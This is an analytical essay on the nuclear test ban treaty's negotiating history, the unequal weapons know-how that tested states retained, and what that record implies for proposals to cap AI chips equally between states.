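# The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the know-how it left unequal, and what this implies for equal AI chip caps

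## What the test ban forbids and what an AI chip cap would forbid

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a 1996 agreement under which states promise never to carry out a nuclear explosion, for weapons or for any other purpose. Every state makes the same promise, but when the treaty opened for signature, the United States had set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions, China 45 and most other states none. Those that had tested kept what they had learned, and critics said the treaty made their lead permanent.

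A similar problem arises in proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by allowing rival states equal numbers of the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems. If one state can do more with each chip, it keeps an advantage under an equal cap. The test ban's thirty-year record offers a way to check that worry, provided the two kinds of agreement are alike in the ways that matter.

### What states learned from nuclear tests

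A nuclear explosive test is one in which a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction releases energy. A neutron splits a heavy atom, such as plutonium, and the split frees more neutrons, which split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 0.9, for example, one initial split leads to about ten in all. If *k* is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows with each round of splits. In a weapon, the reaction ends in about a millionth of a second.

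Designers tested to find out whether a new weapon worked and to measure its yield, the energy it released, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT. They also checked that a fire or a fall would not set off a nuclear explosion, and they exposed military equipment to the radiation. Long after a test, designers could still compare its measurements with the predictions of their weapon codes, the computer programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon behaves, and correct the codes where the two disagreed. Parts of a nuclear explosion happen at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory could reach at the time, so only a test explosion could check the codes for those parts.

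A state that had tested for decades thus had a large test archive (its records and measurements from past explosions) and codes that designers had corrected against that archive. It also had people with tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that come with practice and nobody can fully write down. All of this is retained know-how, meaning what a party keeps when an agreement stops the activity that produced it.

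A test ban also limits the countries that lead in weapons know-how. The National Academy of Sciences report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) noted that under the ban the United States would give up any redesign of the nuclear parts of its weapons that it could not trust without a test.

### Where the treaty draws the line

The treaty's core promise is in Article I, which the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reprints. Each state promises never to set off "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and it may not encourage or help anyone else to carry them out. The words "any other" rule out explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, which could still give a state military knowledge.

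The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the National Academy of Sciences, senior US officials told the Senate in 1999 that, according to the negotiating record, the ban covers every explosion with a nuclear yield greater than zero, an interpretation called the zero-yield reading. "Zero" needs some interpretation, since a few atoms split in any piece of plutonium, even one lying on a shelf. In practice, the dividing line is the chain reaction. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2020), a Congressional Research Service brief, describes the standard as a ban on tests that produce a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech published by the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball said that the five nuclear-weapon states all understand the ban in terms of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and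 China are the only states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as having nuclear weapons.

On that reading, the activities line up as follows, from banned to allowed:

- Full nuclear explosions. The treaty bans them at any yield and in any place, including underground.
- Hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts to grow but releases very little energy. The treaty bans these as well. A US proposal to permit them up to the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT displeased other delegations, which, according to the Acronym Institute, believed that the United States could learn a good deal about weapon design even at that size.
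- Subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material but *k* stays below 1. The treaty allows them. The United States carried out 28 between 1997 and August 2014, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.
- Hydrodynamic tests of weapon assemblies in which other materials stand in for the plutonium or uranium. The treaty allows them.
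- Computer simulation. The treaty allows it and sets no limit on the size of the computer or the quality of the code.

In laser fusion experiments, powerful lasers heat a pellet a few millimetres across until atoms in it fuse, which releases nuclear energy. Under the US government's analysis of the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, these experiments are lawful because the treaty's Article I bans nuclear explosions, not every release of nuclear energy. According to the same analysis, the treaty also permits designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons, as long as nobody explodes one. Even preparing for a test is lawful. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. The United States also opposed it because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

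The analysis gives the view of one party, which had an interest in a long list of permitted work. But the National Academy of Sciences reports that the nuclear-weapon states agreed among themselves on the main points, that hydronuclear tests were banned and that subcritical and hydrodynamic experiments were allowed. The treaty's preamble speaks of "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", but its binding text bans only one means of improving them. The remaining means require lasers, supercomputers and experienced staff, which the United States pays for through stockpile stewardship, its program for maintaining and certifying weapons without explosive tests.

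### Tests by country

The totals below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101 Fact Sheet* (2022), except the US figure, which is from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| State | Tests | First and last test | Position on the treaty, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945, 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 715 | 1949, 1990 | Ratified, then revoked in 2023 |
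| France | 210 | 1960, 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 1952, 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1964, 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006, 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1974, 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998, 1998 | Not signed |

Published totals differ slightly because sources count tests differently. Several devices that explode together at one site count as a single test, a convention that comes from an earlier US–Soviet treaty. NTI's *Global Nuclear Testing 1945-2006* explains that India's two tests of 1998 reportedly involved five devices. The totals in that chart include 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions for declared peaceful purposes and leave out the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United Nations gives the United States 1,032 tests, and those two bombs may account for the difference. Another published US total, 1,054, adds 24 joint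 American and British explosions, which the table counts as British. None of the totals includes the Vela incident, a suspected explosion in 1979. Our World in Data's *Number of nuclear weapons tests* (2026) omits it because no government has officially declared it a nuclear test, despite strong evidence that it was one.

None of this changes the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 85 percent of all tests. But the number of tests is a poor measure of knowledge. China tested about one twenty-third as often as the United States, but this doesn't show that Chinese designers knew one twenty-third as much, since a state may well learn more from its first few tests than from its last few hundred.

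### The treaty's standing in late 2026

The treaty is not in force, although 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it by July 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for its entry into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only 180 days after all 44 states on a named list have ratified it, so any one of them can block it by staying out. Negotiators chose those 44 because they had nuclear weapons or nuclear reactors.

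Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not even signed. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) notes. The count has risen only from 31 in July 2002, when it included Russia, to 35 in 2026.

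In the meantime, restraint on testing is mostly voluntary. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium, a declared pause in testing, in 1991. The US Congress imposed one in 1992 over President George H.W. Bush's objections (Arms Control Association, 2025), and the United States has kept to it since. India and Pakistan declared moratoria after their 1998 tests. States that have signed a treaty also have a duty under international law not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but a state can end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

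Nuclear tests have nonetheless become rare. States have tested on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has openly tested in this century. A network of 307 certified facilities, out of a planned 337, already monitors for explosions. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which makes very small explosions harder to rule out. The United States has accused China of conducting one in June 2020, on evidence that outside monitors found inconclusive. President Donald Trump has also threatened to resume US testing.

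### What an equal AI chip cap would limit

AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI systems need. An AI chip cap is an agreed limit on the AI chips a state may own or use, and an equal cap sets the same limit for each party. Because chips differ greatly in speed, a workable cap would have to measure them in a common unit, such as the total operations they can perform per second. Otherwise a state could stay within the cap while replacing old chips with faster ones.

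A training compute threshold is a different rule, which limits the total FLOP that anyone may use to train a single AI model. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Developers train a model by adjusting it over a long run of computation on large amounts of data, and they measure the run by its total FLOP.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how differently the two rules can limit a state. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second but running at 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Under a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and no chip cap, the state could train a model of the largest permitted size in 29 days, or about a dozen in a year. It could also buy ten times as many chips and use them to train more models, run more copies of each and test more research ideas. Under a cap of 100,000 chips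 and no threshold, it could not add chips, but it could use all of them to train one model for a year and reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly thirteen times the threshold.

Neither rule touches algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Better training methods, better data and better model designs all raise it. To compare parties with equal chips, one multiplies computation by algorithmic efficiency, and the product is effective compute:

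effective compute = computation × algorithmic efficiency

If state A's developers are three times as efficient as state B's, an equal cap leaves A with three times B's effective compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model has a similar result, because A can lawfully train a model that B would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match. Under either rule, how unequal the parties remain depends on the ratio between their efficiencies, which can shrink if B's developers learn A's methods or grow if A's developers find new ones faster.

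The test ban forbids all nuclear explosions, which removes one source of new knowledge for everyone. A chip cap would limit a tool, so AI developers could still train models, run experiments and learn from them. The nuclear agreement most similar to a training compute threshold is the US–Soviet Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which allowed underground tests only up to a yield of 150 kilotons.

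### Three claims about unequal know-how

Complaints about the inequality of the test ban usually combine three claims:

- Some states kept an advantage in know-how when testing stopped.
- The ban preserved that advantage or widened it.
- This was unfair enough to damage the agreement.

One can accept any of these without the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that some states kept an advantage, and the test totals are already some evidence of it. The size of that advantage is much harder to establish, because one has to know what the archives, codes and designers allowed one state to do that another could not.

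Showing that the ban preserved the leaders' advantage requires a comparison with a world in which testing continued, and there the leaders would have kept learning too. Some specialists believe that other countries would have gained more. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, an article for the trade paper *Defense News*, reported experts' agreement that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. This forecast fits the view that the ban protects a US lead. For most countries, though, the CTBT changed little. Some 180 states had already given up nuclear weapons and testing under the NPT, so the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the ban mainly affects the five nuclear-weapon states. An advantage can also fade under a ban, as designers retire and cannot train their successors on live tests.

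Whether unfairness damaged the agreement is a political question that the treaty's failure to enter into force does not settle. Holdouts are states that refuse to sign or ratify an agreement whose success depends on them. If resentment of the leaders' know-how were the main reason for holding out, the holdouts should be the states that had tested little or not at all. India and Pakistan fit, with five tests between them. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest archives of test data, do not. Britain and France, which had also tested more than India ever did, ratified. Each government's stated reasons and its actions at the time are better evidence than the list of holdouts.

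For an equal chip cap, the same three claims need not all be true together. A state might have a large lead in algorithmic efficiency at signing and lose most of it within a year or two as its methods spread. Its rivals could still refuse to sign, because they have to decide while the lead is at its largest and cannot be sure it will shrink.

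## What the negotiating record shows about unequal know-how

Governments argued about unequal know-how from the first year of the test-ban talks, and the nuclear-weapon states argued about it among themselves before India made it a matter of principle. The talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. The Conference's mandate was to negotiate a treaty that would help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons "in all its aspects" and contribute to nuclear disarmament. Delegations never agreed on how much weight to give disarmament.

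### The explosions each nuclear-weapon state wanted to keep

None of the five nuclear-weapon states initially sought a complete ban. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), an observer's account of the talks, each had a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the treaty. In closed meetings, the five reportedly favoured the yields below.

| State | What it wanted to keep | Yield it reportedly favoured (TNT equivalent) | When it accepted zero yield |
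|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very small tests, by agreement among the five, and an easy exit after ten years | 1.8 kilograms | August 1995 |
| Britain | Safety tests "in exceptional circumstances" | 40–50 kilograms | September 1995 |
| Russia | Low-yield tests | At least 10 tons | October 1995 |
| France | Safety tests "in exceptional circumstances" | 100–300 tons | August 1995 |
| China | Explosions for civil purposes such as excavation | Up to several hundred tons | March 1996 for weapon tests, mid-1996 for civil explosions |

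Even the low end of the French range is more than 50,000 times the American figure. According to the Acronym Institute, the other four states lacked the sophisticated American equipment and techniques, so they needed a larger explosion to learn something useful. China's official position was that the treaty should forbid any weapon test that released nuclear energy. It held this position mainly to block a limit of a few kilograms, which it thought would benefit only the United States. Setting the same small limit for every state would have favoured the one with the best instruments.

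The figures are second-hand, however, and they don't measure skill alone. In mid-1995 the US Defense Department pushed for permission to test at up to 500 tons, so American designers evidently had uses for larger explosions too. Still, the dispute shows that the nuclear-weapon states believed the same test was worth more to some of them than to others.

### Zero yield and the experiments outside it

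In March 1995 Australia proposed the wording that became Article I. Delegations at first thought it loose enough to allow very small tests. Britain and France gave up their safety tests in April, shortly before a conference in New York on how long the NPT would last. After the conference extended the treaty indefinitely in May, the Pentagon pushed for a 500-ton limit and France announced a new series of tests. The public outcry helped move governments toward a stricter ban. France endorsed a truly comprehensive ban on 10 August, President Bill Clinton committed the United States to zero yield the next day, and Britain and Russia followed by late October. Most delegations now took the unchanged Australian wording to mean zero yield.

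Technical advice supported Clinton's position. In the JASON report, commissioned by the US Department of Energy, fourteen experts had concluded that tests below a kiloton would be of marginal use in keeping the stockpile safe. Clinton also attached six conditions, known as safeguards. They included stockpile stewardship, continued support for the weapons laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, and the right to leave the treaty if the United States could no longer certify a critical weapon without tests. One can read this as the United States giving up a technique it had nearly stopped needing. But the Pentagon had fought hard for low-yield tests, so at least part of the US government thought the country was losing something.

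The Department of Energy then announced a program of underground subcritical experiments in Nevada. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the United States thereby lost the diplomatic standing it had gained with the zero-yield decision. Every draft with a serious chance of adoption allowed the experiments, but to many non-aligned delegations they looked like proof that weapons work would continue by other means.

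### Proposals to ban more than explosions

By then two governments had tried to widen the ban. On 27 June 1995, Indonesia and India each proposed new wording, and later accounts sometimes confuse the two proposals. The magazine Outlook India reported that India wanted to drop the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation. The Acronym Institute, which reprints India's draft, credits that idea to Indonesia. India may well have supported the idea during the negotiations.

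Indonesia's text would have banned "any nuclear weapon test or any nuclear explosion", making a weapon test illegal even if nothing exploded. India kept the word "explosion" and added a definition adapted from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Under that definition, the ban would have covered any release of nuclear energy caused by assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, with chemical explosives or by other means.

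This wording would have banned hydronuclear tests. Read literally, it would also have banned subcritical experiments, since some atoms split in those too. A computer simulation releases no nuclear energy, so the Indian draft would have left simulation legal, although India repeatedly complained about it in speeches. The draft also left it unclear whether laser fusion would be legal. India wanted to develop laser fusion itself, and it adjusted the text in 1996 after other delegations objected that the draft might ban civilian work.

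Neither proposal won much support. Indonesia withdrew its proposal in February 1996 and accepted the Australian wording. Egypt took up the Indonesian text a few months later, followed by Iran, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, partly out of frustration with the American plan for subcritical experiments. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks that year, nevertheless put the Australian wording into two drafts, and opposition to it faded.

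### Ghose's case against the treaty

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, gave the fullest statement of the inequality argument on 20 August 1996, in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She argued that a test ban should end the development of nuclear weapons, and that a truly comprehensive treaty "should have fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons". Besides explosions, the nuclear-weapon states had subcritical tests, weapon-related uses of lasers, and advanced simulation that drew on extensive data from earlier explosions. She said these techniques would let them reach a fourth generation of nuclear weapons even under a ban on explosions.

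Ghose supported this by comparing the CTBT to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Observer Research Foundation's *CTBT remains an elusive goal* gives the Indian view of that treaty, which is that the superpowers moved their tests underground and the arms race continued unabated. Ghose thought that banning underground explosions in 1996 would do as little to stop new weapons. She also recalled that the nuclear-weapon states had refused a test ban for many years because, they said, they needed tests to keep their weapons safe and reliable. India had doubted this at the time, and now the same states were maintaining their weapons without tests.

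She had already told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June that states had justified tests during the negotiations partly as a way to gather data for simulation. On this view, the last tests before the ban were meant to help those states get around it. She said the emerging treaty seemed to reflect the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon states more than the needs of disarmament.

A freeze on weapons technology would still have left five states with legally recognised arsenals. India therefore wanted the treaty's binding text to describe the ban as a first step toward eliminating nuclear weapons within a "time-bound framework". Ghose explained in August that India wanted a commitment that would start negotiations and was not trying to prescribe a particular period. This demand is closely related to the complaint about simulation, because retained know-how matters less if the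 weapons it serves are due to be destroyed.

Ghose wanted the leading nuclear states to stop. She did not ask in that speech for test data, weapon codes, or extra time for India to catch up.

### Holum's reply

The main American answer came from John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who spoke in Geneva in January 1996 and again in August. In *Statement to the United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament*, Holum (1996) argued that states could keep existing weapons in working order without explosions, but could not develop new ones with confidence, even if they had tested a great many times.

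Without tests, he said, the nuclear-weapon states could not confidently pursue an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, a so-called nuclear shotgun, microwave weapons, or weapons with an enhanced electromagnetic pulse or enhanced radiation. Nor could they develop very small "mini-nukes" and "micro-nukes". The ban would mostly restrict states that had nuclear weapons or were keeping open the option of building them, since the NPT already bound nearly everyone else.

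Holum also rejected the charge of discrimination. He said the treaty set the same rule for everyone. Since a country could build simple nuclear weapons without testing, he argued, the ban would mainly stop any country from developing more advanced ones. He called the demand for a disarmament timetable a strategy of failure, because making one goal conditional on another would mean achieving neither.

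Much of this is compatible with what Ghose said, since a ban can stop the leaders from developing radically new weapons and still let them improve the ones they have. Ghose and Holum directly disagreed about whether laboratory techniques could produce new types. In August Holum promised that American stewardship would not make this possible (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting*, 1996). Neither speaker offered evidence that an outsider could check, and Holum was trying to repair the damage from the subcritical announcement.

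Mistry (1998) observed in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that a test ban hardly affects a state that would be content with a crude bomb of the Hiroshima type, but greatly affects one that wants something more advanced. States with data from earlier tests and alternatives such as simulation are less restricted. By 1996 India had set off one nuclear device, in 1974, and had kept open the option of building nuclear weapons since then. If Mistry is right, an equal rule most restricted countries in India's position, which had begun to build up know-how but had not got far.

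### Why the treaty left simulation alone

In refusing to ban simulation and other laboratory work, governments said that nobody could check such a ban and that they did not want one.

In August, Holum spoke of "the impossibility of verifying such constraints". Mistry thought that even checking for subcritical experiments would require inspectors to watch possible test sites and laboratories around the clock, that most states would not have tolerated this, and that a country might still experiment undetected. Simulations are even harder to detect, because a calculation produces no shock wave or radioactive gas.

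From January 1996, India answered that "artificial limits on verification" should not determine what the treaty prohibited. There was a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspection system. But India had changed its mind since 1993, when it called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty. By early 1996, Indian negotiators felt that the talks had lost the balance between scope and verification.

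Governments also objected to such a ban for reasons other than monitoring. Holum insisted that non-explosive work on the safety and reliability of the remaining weapons had to continue. Most delegations thought that non-explosive testing lay outside the purpose of a test ban, even if restricting it might be desirable. Many of the governments that raised these objections also called simulation impossible to monitor, so their speeches do not show what they would have done if monitoring had been possible. Clinton's safeguards are better evidence, because he had tied the acceptance of zero yield to a strong stewardship program. This suggests that the United States would have refused a ban on simulation even with perfect inspections.

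The same pair of obstacles could confront anyone who tried to add limits on algorithm research to an AI chip cap.

### What the preamble conceded

Unable to change the binding text, the non-aligned states tried to put their understanding of the treaty into its preamble. India proposed a paragraph making the end of "qualitative improvement and development" the treaty's principal objective, along with three references to eliminating nuclear weapons on some timetable. Thirteen other non-aligned states asked for the preamble to state that the treaty "should end" the development and improvement of nuclear weapons.

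France, Britain and the United States refused to name this as an objective, or even as an aspiration. They would accept only a description of it as a result of the ban. In the final text, the states recognise that stopping nuclear explosions is an effective disarmament measure because it *constrains* the improvement of weapons in general and *ends* the development of advanced new types. The concession was in the choice of verbs, since only the second would end. Holum had drawn the same distinction in January. Disarmament appears as a "systematic process" and an ultimate goal, without a date.

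One of India's January proposals did make it into the treaty. When parties hold a conference to review the treaty, usually after ten years, they must also consider whether they are achieving the purposes in the preamble. This gives critics of laboratory weapons work a place to raise objections, but only once the treaty is in force.

India might have won more. According to the Acronym Institute, it refused to work on a joint text with the other non-aligned states and said it would negotiate only with the five nuclear-weapon states, on the basis of its own proposals. The three Western nuclear-weapon states replied that they would not strengthen the preamble unless India committed to signing. They had already decided that India was demanding a timetable to justify a later refusal to sign, and they barely engaged with the substance.

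### How the entry-into-force rule gave holdouts a veto

In 1994 delegations had about a dozen formulas for when the treaty should take effect. India, then relaxed about the question, suggested ratification by a "reasonable and representative" group and said certain key countries had to be included from the start. Mistry takes this as a sign that India expected to join.

Britain, Russia and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, wanted a strict rule that the treaty could not enter into force without all five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The United States, Japan, Canada and most members of the European Union preferred a more flexible rule. Russia did not explain its position in the Conference, but Britain, China and Pakistan gave much the same reason for theirs. Pakistan said that if one country kept the right to test, no one could expect the countries it threatened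 to accept a one-sided restraint. China argued that disarmament and non-proliferation would both suffer unless every nuclear-capable state joined.

India saw the danger to its own position and tried to escape. A few weeks in the summer of 1996 decided the matter:

- On 28 May, Ramaker's first draft made entry into force depend on 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India was one of them.
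- On 20 June, Ghose announced that India would not sign the treaty as it stood and would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide. Ramaker offered a more flexible, four-stage rule the same day, but Britain and Russia rejected it at once.
- On 26 June, India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list.
- On 28 June, Ramaker presented the list of 44 states that is still in the treaty, and India was on that one too.

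The United States disliked the rule but endorsed the draft in July because it feared that changing any article would unravel the rest. Holum acknowledged that many states thought the provision "tantamount to neutering the treaty". He disagreed, and expected the reluctant governments to change their minds before too long. In her foreword to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the talks, Patricia Lewis wrote that states had burdened the treaty with this provision because they believed they could not otherwise agree on the treaty.

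The rule protected its supporters from having to give up testing while a rival remained free to continue. But it also gave each of the 44 states a veto to use for any reason.

India also had a veto in Geneva, where the Conference needed consensus, and it used that one first. It was especially angry that the text of 28 June, which was supposed to be final, was then changed for China. China wanted on-site inspections to be harder to order, and the United States agreed to require 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. India had asked that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its request was not accepted. In mid-August India blocked the adoption of the treaty and refused to let the text go to New York even as an attachment to a report.

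Australia then bypassed the Conference by submitting the same text to the UN General Assembly on 22 August. The Assembly does not need consensus, and on 10 September it adopted the text by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. Although India could not block adoption there, it could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it.

### How much of India's refusal the inequality argument explains

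An ambassador's speech proves that a government made an argument and when, but not that the argument drove its decision. A government that only wanted to keep its nuclear option would have had reason to give the same speech. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the US ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it opposed the ban just to maintain its nuclear option. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, pointed out that India had not insisted on a disarmament timetable in 1993, when it sponsored the UN resolution calling for the talks. Both men had their own reasons to think badly of India's motives, so India's conduct is better evidence of them.

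The timing of India's shift counts against the inequality argument. In 1994 the United States had by far the largest test archive, yet India was enthusiastic about the treaty and did not ask for more than zero yield. Other non-aligned states, including Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, sought a wider ban. According to Mistry, India's position hardened after the NPT conference of May 1995, which made the NPT permanent without a firm commitment to disarm. French and Chinese tests soon afterwards reinforced the change. In Ghose's defence, the American plan for subcritical experiments was also new, and it made little sense to fight over laboratory work while the nuclear-weapon states were still asking to keep real explosions.

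Other countries had the same complaint but acted differently. During the General Assembly debate, many governments regretted that the treaty did not adequately prohibit non-explosive testing, but nearly all of those present then voted for it. They had mostly given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they lost very little by accepting the ban, while India and Pakistan still had a nuclear option to lose. Pakistan's Akram shared several of India's criticisms, including that the ban was too narrow, but his government was prepared to accept the text as a basis for consensus. It would not sign without a change in its "regional situation", which meant India above all, so its refusal had little to do with American supercomputers.

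India's refusal to sign was also a separate decision from its veto in Geneva. Indian officials said they would have let the treaty go forward without India if it had not required India's ratification to enter into force. Ghose told the Conference in August that India's strongest objections were to the article containing this requirement. The inequality argument can therefore help explain why India stayed out of the treaty, but it does much less to explain why India tried to stop everyone else from adopting it.

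Mistry, whose study the US Department of Energy funded, puts more weight on sovereignty and domestic politics. India held a general election in April and May 1996 and had three governments in quick succession, the last a weak minority coalition. In March India had told the Conference that nuclear weapons were not essential to its security, but in June, three weeks after the coalition took office, Ghose cited national security and the weapons programs of neighbouring countries. The Indian press reacted more strongly to the entry-into-force rule than to the security argument, because newspapers could present the rule as foreign pressure on a sovereign country. By late August the foreign minister, Inder Gujral, was telling parliament that the debate represented "a national consensus" (official record, Gujral 1996, *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*).

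Mistry concludes that India could have signed if the talks had finished in 1994 or 1995, when its government had a majority and faced no election that year. His evidence is that in the 1960s and 1990s, strong Indian governments accepted nuclear restraint and weak ones rejected it. This pattern rests on only five periods, so it is suggestive at best. If he is right, two nuclear-weapon states share the blame for India not signing. As the Acronym Institute (1996) reported, China prevented an early conclusion because it wanted to continue testing, and France did so because it wanted to keep the option of testing until it had elected a new president.

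A 1994 survey of the Indian elite suggests that the demand for disarmament was more credible than India's critics thought. In the survey, 57 percent of respondents supported the existing policy of neither building nuclear weapons nor renouncing them. Of these, 58 percent, or about a third of the whole sample, would have given up the nuclear option if the nuclear-weapon states had agreed to a time-bound disarmament framework. At the end of August 1996, Prakash Shah, India's ambassador in New York, was still offering to negotiate a treaty on those terms (United Nations 1996). The offer carried little risk for India because none of the nuclear-weapon states was going to accept it.

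India never signed the treaty, but its tone softened soon after it tested in May 1998. In September its prime minister told the United Nations that India wanted to bring talks on joining the treaty to a successful conclusion. The American archive of test data was as large as ever, and no one had agreed to a disarmament timetable. This suggests that freedom to test had mattered more to India than the American lead. A defender of Ghose could reply that the tests gave India some data of its own and so reduced the inequality that bothered it most.

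The inequality argument probably shaped what India demanded and helped make its refusal respectable at home and among non-aligned states. It only weakly explains the timing of the refusal, which owed more to security concerns, an unstable government and anger at the entry-into-force rule.

### Whether the 2017 prohibition treaty closes the gap

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021, comes much closer to what Ghose wanted. Under Article 1, parties promise never to develop, test, produce or possess nuclear weapons. A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must destroy them under a legally binding, time-bound plan.

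Running a weapon code to design a new warhead would count as developing a nuclear weapon on any ordinary reading, but the treaty does not define "develop" or mention simulation. The inspections it requires of non-nuclear members mainly check nuclear material and would not reveal what someone was computing. The treaty has therefore extended the prohibition without solving the verification problem that Holum raised in 1996.

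Its larger limitation is that none of the nuclear-armed states has joined, and a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. India also stayed away from the negotiations, but this is only weak evidence that its earlier demands were insincere, since it had always asked for disarmament that would include the five nuclear-weapon states. For now, the ban on development applies almost entirely to countries that have no nuclear tests to draw on and no weapon codes to give up.

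## What technical reviews say can be learned without a nuclear explosion

Experts with security clearances could judge better than Ghose or Holum whether laboratories could produce new types of nuclear weapon without explosions. In four reviews between 1994 and 2012, they told the US government that a country with a large archive of test data can keep its existing weapons working without further tests. They were much more doubtful that it could confidently field weapons unlike those it had tested. Critics replied that the laboratories could still do a great deal of design work, and the reviewers agreed with them to a surprising extent.

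### Who wrote the reviews and what they saw

The two earliest reviews came from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. In *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) reviewed the Energy Department's plan for a stewardship program that Congress had called for. They judged the plan by what it would add to science, to the weapons laboratories' skills and to confidence in the weapons. They concluded that the United States would need a strong program to maintain that confidence under a test ban.

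Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, also chaired the 1995 study whose advice on small tests supported President Clinton's zero-yield decision. In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues examined the evidence for every weapon type the United States planned to keep. Their co-authors included Seymour Sack of the Livermore weapons laboratory and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos. The government released the summary and kept the full text secret.

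The National Academy of Sciences began its review in 2000, after the Senate had voted against ratifying the treaty. John Holdren of Harvard University chaired a committee of eleven, which included two former directors of weapons laboratories and a retired admiral. According to the Academy, the members had extensive access to secret material, and all their meetings after the first were classified. They agreed on a draft in December 2000, but security checks and peer review delayed publication until 2002. A later committee of the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, updated the review in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), when it could draw on ten more years of experience without tests.

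The four reviews are not independent of one another. Sack and the physicist Richard Garwin worked on both the 1995 JASON study and the 2002 academy report. Wolfgang Panofsky worked on the 1994 study and the 2002 report, and Drell was one of the academy's outside reviewers. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, commissioned the JASON studies and helped pay for the 2002 report. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*, a critique of the 1994 study, objected that many JASON members, including Drell, had close ties to the department. It added that they had never shown why a nuclear deterrent required most of the proposed program.

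Conservatives also criticized Drell, for changing his position. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that a panel under Drell had told Congress in 1990 that tests were necessary, and that Drell had stood by this as late as 1992. A change in US policy partly explains the shift. The 1995 study assumed that the United States would develop no new weapon designs, a policy that President Bush announced only in 1992. An expert can consistently believe that a country needs tests to develop new weapons but not to maintain its old ones.

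### Why a weapon code needs a test archive

A weapon code combines equations that physicists trust with approximations for processes they cannot calculate exactly or measure in a laboratory. Designers check the code against past tests to look for errors in those approximations.

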